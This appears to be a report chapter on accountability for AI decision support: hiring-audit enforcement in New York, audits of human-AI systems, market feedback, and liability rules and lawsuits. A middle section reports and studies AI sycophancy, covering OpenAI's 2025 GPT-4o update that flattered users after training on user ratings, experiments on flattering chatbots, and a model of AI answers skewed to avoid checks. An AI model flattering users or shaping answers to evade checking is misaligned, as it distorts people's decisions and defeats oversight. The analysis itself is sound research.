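In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 helpline never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

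The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller later checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. This is the more worrying result because these employers had at least published something.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Without those changes, employers that publish nothing face little risk of enforcement.

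Enforcement may soon become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their hiring tools but, unlike New York's, does not require them to audit the tools, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

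Local Law 144 makes coverage depend on how much an employer relies on a tool, which employers have no duty to measure and outsiders cannot see. More inspectors would not fix this rule. Wright and colleagues seem right to propose covering any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and putting every audit in one public repository.

### Auditing the model together with its users

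Even a flawless audit under Local Law 144 would examine only the tool's output. Gerchick and colleagues note that this is incomplete, because other tools and human decision-makers also assess applicants. Accuracy tests have the same limit, because harm depends on which errors the reviewer misses, and testing the model alone cannot predict that.

Suppose two products each make 1,000 recommendations. Product A is wrong 100 times, always through obvious slips such as swapped digits. Product B is wrong only 50 times, but always on points that require knowing a technical rule. B would score better in an audit of the software alone. But at the detection rates from the greenhouse gas experiment (82% for obvious slips, 31% for errors involving the rules), reviewers would miss 18 of A's errors and about 35 of B's, leaving aside any right answers they rejected.

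A fair tool doesn't guarantee fair decisions either. The "fair" AI in the European Commission's experiment would have passed an audit for nationality bias, but the decisions people made with it would have failed.

Users' responses to alerts can also distort the accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ failure. A doctor who trusts a false alert may order both, and the false alarm can then enter the data as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model. This is only partly reassuring, because the old model had already been sending alerts to the same hospitals.

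Designers can fairly object that they don't control how a hospital staffs its night shift, and that a test of the model alone is cheap, repeatable and shows whose fault an error is. They should remain responsible for that test, and the deployer should be responsible for a second test of the decisions made with the system.

At the sepsis hospital, the standard for the second audit could be that doctors using the software must make fewer errors than either the doctors or the software would make alone. The auditor draws 1,000 cases, including patients for whom no alert fired. Two outside doctors read each chart, without seeing the score or what the ward did, and decide whether the patient needed treatment. The auditor then compares their verdicts with the software's advice, the ward doctor's first judgement and the final decision.

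Using the hospital's earlier figures, auditors who tested only the model would report 90% accuracy. Auditors who tested the whole system would fail the hospital, because the final decisions contain more errors than the software's advice, and would trace the extra errors to the doctors' overrides. The hospital would repeat the test after changing the screen or the training.

Such an audit is expensive because two doctors each reading 1,000 charts, at ten minutes a chart, need about 333 hours in total. The sample contains only 100 wrong recommendations, so the estimate that doctors catch 30% of them could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Comparing wards or groups of patients would take more cases. The auditor could find out what doctors would decide without advice by having the software calculate scores on some wards without showing them to doctors. The four health systems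 did this with Epic's old model after switching to the new one.

### Who pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the city keeps no list of approved firms, and the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports unfavorable results may lose next year's contract.

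One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the results private. The public can't tell which explanation is true, which hurts honest auditors and helps dishonest ones.

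There is some reason to distrust outside auditors. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found false data from both regulated firms and the auditors who checked them. A regulator could weaken auditors' incentive to favor the firms they audit by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a common fund and rechecking some of their work. Publishing every audit that an employer commissions would also keep employers from hiding the ones their tools failed.

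### When a certificate raises trust more than safety

A vendor in New York claimed its bias audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and displayed every result in green.

Claims like these could change how people use a tool. The West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as well tested, but the young public sample barely did. Because the two groups responded differently and a line about testing differs from a certificate, we don't know how large the effect would be on doctors or recruiters.

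At the sepsis hospital, 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong and doctors catch 30% of those, so 70 wrong recommendations per 1,000 get through. Suppose an audit leads to repairs and a certificate, and the doctors then trust the software more and catch only 10% of its wrong recommendations. The repairs would have to cut the software's error rate to below 7.8% before fewer wrong recommendations got through. But the extra trust would also stop doctors from rejecting some correct advice.

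A narrower certificate should do less harm. It would name the version, threshold, site and groups that the auditor tested, give the error rate for each, and expire when the designer changes the model. New York's audits give much less information. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the type of job in 62% of them, or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, they also struggled to tell whether a tool's results changed between 2023 and 2024 because the tool had changed.

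## Market feedback: when buyers and users discipline the designer

The outside audit of Epic's first sepsis model could not make hospitals stop using it. Their own dissatisfaction might have, through market feedback, the pressure that customers put on a designer when they complain, refuse to pay or leave. (Such pressure may have helped to bring about Epic's better second version, though nobody has shown that it did.)

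For an error to cost the designer money, five things have to happen:

1. The system gives a wrong recommendation.
2. Someone notices that it was wrong.
3. That person blames the system, not the reviewer, the data or bad luck.
4. The person complains to whoever pays for the system, or stops using it.
5. The designer loses more revenue than a repair would cost.

Market feedback works well for a navigation app. A driver sent to the wrong place notices at once, knows what to blame and can install another app for free. Suppose instead that a vendor's sepsis software makes 1,000 harmful errors a year. People notice a fifth of them, blame the software for half of those, and report 30% of that half to the hospital's management. If one report in ten affects a purchase, three of the 1,000 errors affect the vendor's revenue. The figures are invented, but the shares multiply, so one very small share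 can protect the vendor even if the others are large.

### Why so few errors cost the designer money

A recruiter who reads the top 30 of 400 applications never learns how the other 370 people would have done in the job. The employer sees bad hires and may complain about them, but it cannot see the good applicants it missed. Bail decisions have the same imbalance. A released defendant who commits a crime may be in the newspaper the next day, while nobody can point to the detained defendant who would have behaved well. A designer who responds to complaints will therefore tend to make the tool stricter, whether or not it was too lenient.

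Advice is often what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair can't tell whether it needed the new part. A hospital is in the same position when a patient recovers after an alert and a course of antibiotics.

Some questions have no agreed right answer, such as when a manager asks a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) which of two suppliers to choose. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose testing how stable such advice is. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, reword it or reorder the options, add details, and then move to related situations. Advice that changes at either of the first two steps gets the lowest rating, and advice that survives all four gets the highest. On 100 test questions, higher ratings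 were associated with more agreement among independent people for all seven models, and the association was statistically significant for six. A buyer could use such tests to reject unstable advice. They are less useful for finding a consistent error, since a tool that always undervalues experience abroad would appear stable.

People who notice a fault may not blame the designer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who thought ChatGPT too agreeable blamed its training, some suspected a business decision to keep them engaged, and some held users responsible. When a sepsis alert is wrong, people could also blame a faulty thermometer, the hospital's threshold or the doctor who signed off. The vendor also gets no complaint when doctors correct the software's mistakes without reporting them.

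The person harmed is often not the customer. Suppose 400 people apply for five posts and 40 of them would do the job well. If the ranking tool wrongly puts 20 of those 40 near the bottom, the employer can still fill every post from the other 20 and loses little or nothing. The 20 people who lost their chance have no contract to cancel.

A dissatisfied buyer may still stay with its vendor because switching is expensive. Suppose a rival sepsis product would save a hospital £100,000 a year, but moving to it would cost £600,000 in new connections to the record system, staff training and testing. Over a five-year contract the hospital would lose £100,000 by switching, so its current vendor can keep the contract despite offering £100,000 a year less value. Some of the switching cost is hard to avoid because the hospital has to test any new product on its own patients.

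### When users reward flattery

A designer can also receive plenty of feedback and learn the wrong thing from it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged some people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the kinds that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

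The warning signs were weak. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

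This is the company's own early assessment, which also lists changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors. User feedback also helped end the episode, since OpenAI monitored it for two days before reversing the update. Few designers of decision-support systems could react so quickly. OpenAI could watch how people used its product and replace the model for everyone in about a day, and users could see the flattery themselves.

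A vendor of sepsis software could make a similar mistake by treating every accepted recommendation as a success. In the hypothetical hospital, the software was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the doctors' first judgements were right in 850. If the vendor trained the software to repeat the doctor's first judgement, acceptance would rise from 92.5% to 100%. But correct final decisions would fall from 885 to 850, because the software would no longer correct the doctors' errors.

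Experiments confirm that people can prefer advice that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

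In two other experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Flattering replies again made participants more certain that they were right. Across all three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, and many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, and they want regulators to consider requiring tests of a model's behaviour before release.

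Nobody knows who was right in the 800 real quarrels, so the forum disputes give firmer evidence of worse judgement. The non-sycophantic chatbot also disapproved of the user, and the experiments had no neutral version, so some of the preference may be dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

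### Does competition make flattery worse?

If users always rewarded more flattery, competing designers would keep adding it. Two experiments suggest that designers may already have reached the point where users stop rewarding more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one.

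In a separate task, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The two flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. Because the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, a politer accurate version might have narrowed the gap. The discussions also did not measure accuracy, so the participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers.

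Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a small preference against extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investments and gifts, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. All 102 other models tested, from 17 companies, gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

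Ordinary chatbots also did less damage than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who initially leaned towards opposite choices and found that the two groups moved closer together after the conversation, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the groups would move further apart, as would happen if flattery hardened people's views. The chatbot's arguments were slanted, but they still contained useful facts and objections. This benefit almost disappeared with the more sycophantic version.

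Competition does not seem to be steadily increasing flattery, but it may be keeping it too high, since users in Naveed and Fain's experiment liked the more accurate version less than the ordinary one. The effect probably also depends on the subject, because someone in a quarrel has more pride at stake than someone choosing between investments.

Users' habits of checking can create flattery too, even if they don't enjoy it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show this in a mathematical model. A company advertises how precise its AI is, but the AI is less precise on the user's topic. The user starts with an expectation μ, and the evidence the AI sees points to s. The honest answer lies between them:

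honest answer = μ + β(s − μ)

Here β runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the AI's precision. Suppose a ward manager expects a patient to stay 10 days and the evidence points to 20. An AI as good as advertised, with β = 0.9, would answer 19. The actual AI has β = 0.5, so its honest answer is 15.

Precise models give bolder answers, so a company that wants its model to look precise has a reason to exaggerate, for example by having it answer 17. Cheng and Reshidi prove that exaggeration remains the company's best policy if the manager checks all answers equally often, though more checking reduces the exaggeration. But if the manager checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the best policy makes at least some answers sycophantic. The AI might then answer 13, because answers near the manager's expectation are checked less often.

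In this model, complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however users check its answers. The result rests on strong assumptions, including that users know the company's policy and reason perfectly about it, and it is not evidence that any company behaves this way. But many people check only the answers that surprise them, so the result gives buyers a reason to test some unsurprising answers too.

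### Leaving a good system after visible mistakes

Users can also abandon software that predicts better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict MBA students' performance from their application data. Some participants first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

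Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Confidence in the model was 2.49 out of 5 among people who had seen only its predictions, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing themselves make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose their own predictions. The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made almost twice as much error as the model.

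Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues saw 10 or 15 predictions, so the results do not show that a single failure drives people away. Their choice was also all or nothing, unlike in most decision support. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

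*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even a person with little expertise can recognise. These errors put people off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In the two experiments that tested it, participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. The apparent special intolerance of machines may therefore be partly a reasonable reaction to an adviser who seems incompetent.

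The number of errors buyers notice is a poor guide to which product they should choose. In the discussion of audits, one product made many obvious mistakes and the other made fewer but subtler ones. Reviewers caught most of the obvious mistakes, so less bad advice got past them from the first product than from the second. Buyers who react to the errors they can see will probably still leave the first product for the second. Designers therefore have more reason to remove embarrassing mistakes than harmful ones.

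### When voters supply the pressure

Defendants can't choose which court sets their bail, but in much of the United States voters can remove a judge. If public pressure improves decisions, judges should use a risk score more effectively when an election is near. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests this with 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017. They heard very similar cases to the other judges, so the researchers could compare how the two groups' decisions changed around the vote.

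As described earlier, judges were more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain defendants when their own election was near. Detained defendants have fewer chances to miss court or commit new crimes, so misconduct should have fallen, but it barely did. This suggests that many of the additional people in jail would have caused no trouble, although with only 17 judges, the study could have missed a modest benefit. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* concludes that scrutiny, at least from competitive partisan elections, does not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

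The judges' behaviour makes sense, because voters hear about crimes by released defendants but seldom about needless detentions. The pressure fell on the judges, not on the company or agency that designed the score. The judges responded by relying on the score more, which gave the designer no reason to improve it.

### Giving buyers more leverage

Public agencies buy many of these systems and, unlike ordinary customers, can write performance requirements into their contracts. A public hospital might pay £200,000 a year for sepsis software and withhold £20,000 for each percentage point by which the software's error rate exceeds 8%. At an error rate of 10%, the vendor would lose £40,000 a year without the hospital having to cancel the contract.

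The hospital must measure errors by reviewing a random sample of charts, including those of patients who triggered no alert. If it used acceptance rates or satisfaction scores instead, it would be paying the designer for pleasing users rather than for reducing errors. It should also allow for chance. With 1,000 charts and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate could easily be off by almost two points, which would move the penalty by nearly £40,000 either way. Averaging over several years would be fairer to both sides.

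Contract terms can also make it easier to leave a vendor. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single vendor when they buy AI. For the hospital, such protection would mean the right to export its logs in a usable format and the old vendor's help in switching to a new one. The hospital would also want the vendor to disclose faults that other hospitals had found.

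Published error rates help buyers who cannot afford their own tests, as long as everyone defines an error the same way and uses the same rule for which cases to count. Epic's second model caught 60% or about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, depending on which cases were counted, and a vendor that can choose between such figures will advertise the higher one.

Shared incident reports can reveal faults too rare for one buyer to recognise. If a fault harms one patient per hospital every two years, each hospital may put it down to bad luck, but 100 hospitals sharing reports would see about 50 cases a year. The reports still include only errors that somebody noticed and blamed on the software. Ranking vendors by the number of reports can also mislead buyers, because a vendor that makes reporting easy will look worse than one that discourages it.

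Insurers can price a system's risk before an individual buyer has suffered any harm, because they see claims from many customers. They can charge less to designers who test their products, or refuse to cover those who don't. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) from general liability cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells policies that pay out when an AI product falls short of the performance its designer guaranteed.

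An insurance exclusion leaves the designer or the deployer to bear the loss, so each has a reason to test the system or demand a guarantee from the other. This only works if they read the policy, and an exclusion for generative AI may not apply to a sepsis score from an ordinary predictive model. Premiums depend on the claims an insurer expects to pay, so a bad hiring tool may be cheap to insure because the good applicants it rejects never find out why and file few claims.

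## Liability: who pays when advice causes harm

Someone harmed by bad advice can try four main routes to compensation. The rules differ between countries, but in outline they work like this:

| Route | Who may have to pay | What the claimant must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the reviewer | The doctor, or the hospital as the doctor's employer | The doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor would, and proper care would have prevented the harm | Following an approved tool was reasonable |
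| Negligence by the deployer | The hospital | The hospital chose, set up or staffed the system carelessly, and this led to the harm | A qualified doctor was there to catch mistakes |
| Product liability | The designer | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The doctor made the decision and might have made it anyway |
| Discrimination law | The employer, and sometimes the designer | The employer treated someone worse because of a trait such as age or race, or used a practice that screened out one group disproportionately | Recruiters, not the software, turned people down |

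### Would the doctor have done the same anyway?

Whichever legal route a claimant takes, they have to show that the defendant's mistake caused the harm. English and American courts usually require them to show that this is more likely than not. When a doctor decides how to use the software's advice in treating a patient, a claim against the designer also depends on what the doctor would have done if the software had worked differently.

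Suppose each of the 70 wrong sepsis recommendations accepted by doctors at the hypothetical hospital injured a patient. The software changed the doctor's mind in 20 of these cases and confirmed a mistake the doctor had already made in the other 50. If nobody recorded the doctors' first judgements, each patient can show only a 29% chance (20 in 70) that the outcome would have been better without the software. All 70 claims against the vendor could then fail, even though its software caused 20 of the injuries. If the log included first judgements, those 20 patients could show that the software had changed their doctor's mind.

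The answer changes if the court asks what would have happened with software that worked. When the doctors started out wrong and the advice was right, they corrected themselves 55% of the time. At that rate, correct advice would have prevented harm to about 27 of the other 50 patients as well. Each patient's chance of avoiding harm would then have been about 68%, and all 70 might win. This second comparison seems fairer in a claim about a defective product, since the patient's complaint is that the product failed. But a wrong recommendation is not automatically a defect, and courts may be reluctant to decide one patient's case on averages. Albright's finding that recommendations change bail decisions has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what influenced a particular judge in a particular case.

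### The moral crumple zone

A claimant who cannot establish how the software influenced a decision can still name the person who signed off on it. That person may then become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

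One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

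The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But she objects that the rules left nobody else to blame. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. A hospital that buys software on the understanding that "the clinician remains responsible" has made a similar arrangement.

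Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public and the courts focused on the manufacturer's responsibility. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that months of investigation had taken place before the press took an interest. The first of these facts rarely protects people who review a decision-support system's advice, because in principle they could nearly always have rejected it.

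Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often people misplace blame in this way. Experiments with mock jurors give a better idea of what a doctor might face in court.

### Sued for following, sued for ignoring

A doctor who follows wrong advice may have to explain why they didn't notice the error, but if they reject correct advice, they have to explain why they ignored a warning that is now in the patient's record.

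Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown, and colleagues tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice. According to Healthcare IT News, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every story, the patient was harmed. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor's decision had been.

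Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that people judged doctors who accepted standard advice from an AI more favourably than those who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose were no safer from liability than those who followed it. Tobia and colleagues call this a "follow both" pattern, in which people give credit for standard care and for following the AI, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

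Radiologists seem to face a harsher version of this. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment, led by Grayson Baird of Brown University, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI had spotted it. If the AI had missed it too, they were no less likely to hold the radiologist responsible than if no AI had been used, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

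Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when told what share of the AI's all-clears missed something and what share of its warnings were false. These error rates are relevant because a radiologist who dismisses a warning may have acted sensibly if the software's warnings are usually false. Their effect on jurors also gives radiologists a personal interest in published error rates.

A follow-up with 282 participants used the case of a stroke patient whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The researchers did not investigate why, but two readings may look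 more careful.

Overall, these experiments suggest that openly disagreeing with software is riskier for a clinician than agreeing with it. If clinicians believe this, fear of lawsuits will encourage them to rely on the software too much. A radiologist can avoid the worst position in court by ordering a follow-up test whenever the AI flags something. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests, a concern that one of the researchers raises in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

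Real trials may turn out differently. Jurors hear experts and deliberate together, as one of Tobia's co-authors points out in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. Many disputes also settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers settle cases by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes may matter even then.

### The EU's new product liability rules

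From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to sue the designer. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and an injured person does not have to prove that the designer was careless. The 1985 rules still cover products that reached the market earlier, although a large enough software update can bring an older product under the new rules.

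Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it. According to the recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, this includes foreseeable lapses of concentration, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. A patient could therefore argue that a sepsis vendor should have expected tired doctors to accept its advice, even if the manual told them what to check. No court has yet decided whether expected use includes automation bias.

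For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, the rules also require courts to consider whether the product failed to do so. A patient could therefore use a system's failure to flag sepsis as evidence of a defect. But no alarm catches every case, so a court would still have to decide how many missed cases the public should accept. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

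Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the designer must disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the designer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which can include a rule requiring it to keep logs
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

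If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it may with machine learning, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The designer can try to rebut all these presumptions. The European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, wants official guidance on how to apply them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

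These disclosure rules apply to the parties in the lawsuit. A patient who sues only the vendor may be unable to get the hospital's record of the doctor's first judgement unless national law provides another way.

Under the directive, if a defective score and a doctor's negligence together injure a patient, the patient can recover the full amount from the designer, who may then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows it. This may be the directive's most important provision for decision support, because it stops the designer from reducing what it owes the patient by blaming the person who used the system.

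The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help a job applicant whom a ranking tool placed 370th, or CK, the Austrian customer refused a €10 phone contract. National governments must also write the directive into their own law. By August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, while eight other countries had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025, since updated).

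A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 at which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for an injured patient, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not create a right to compensation.

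Reviving the old text would not have helped that patient much either. Its fifteenth recital excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then acted on it, on the grounds that causation is no harder to prove in them than in cases without AI. The evidence from the 70 sepsis patients suggests that it is harder. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, argues for a new law in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, but that law would matter here only if it covered decision support.

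### American lawsuits over advice

In the United States, the best-known case about a recommendation tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined him. According to the May 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

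The court let the case against Workday continue, although Workday did not employ the applicants or reject them in its own name. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the case survived because Workday might count as an "agent" of its customers, which had delegated to it the work of advancing and rejecting candidates. By this reasoning, the more an employer relies on the ranking, the more the vendor looks like a participant in the decision.

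In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court treated Workday's recommendation system as a unified policy, although Workday may contest this once both sides have exchanged evidence. If employers used the rankings very differently, the applicants may struggle to keep their claims in one action.

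The applicants have had mixed success since then. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused them Workday's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in their work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A company can therefore test its product for bias and withhold the results from the people most likely to need them.

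In June the court allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. It also let one woman, who had asthma and had survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. HR Dive reports that in her complaint she linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.

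Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it disproportionately affects older people. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

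The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued the insurer, alleging that it had used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool is only "a guide" and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

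Whether the tool was only a guide depends partly on what managers expected of their staff. According to STAT reporting described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin would be less than five hours. If the families can prove that this target existed, they will have strong evidence that the company wanted its staff to follow the tool, and having a human reviewer will be a much weaker defence.

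In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These include documents on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports.

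By August the two sides were arguing about money. The families want damages to include what members overpaid for their insurance, as their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains. They might then not have to prove, for each patient, that the tool changed a decision. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

State governments have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which advises people directly, with no professional in between. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe even though it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

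### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

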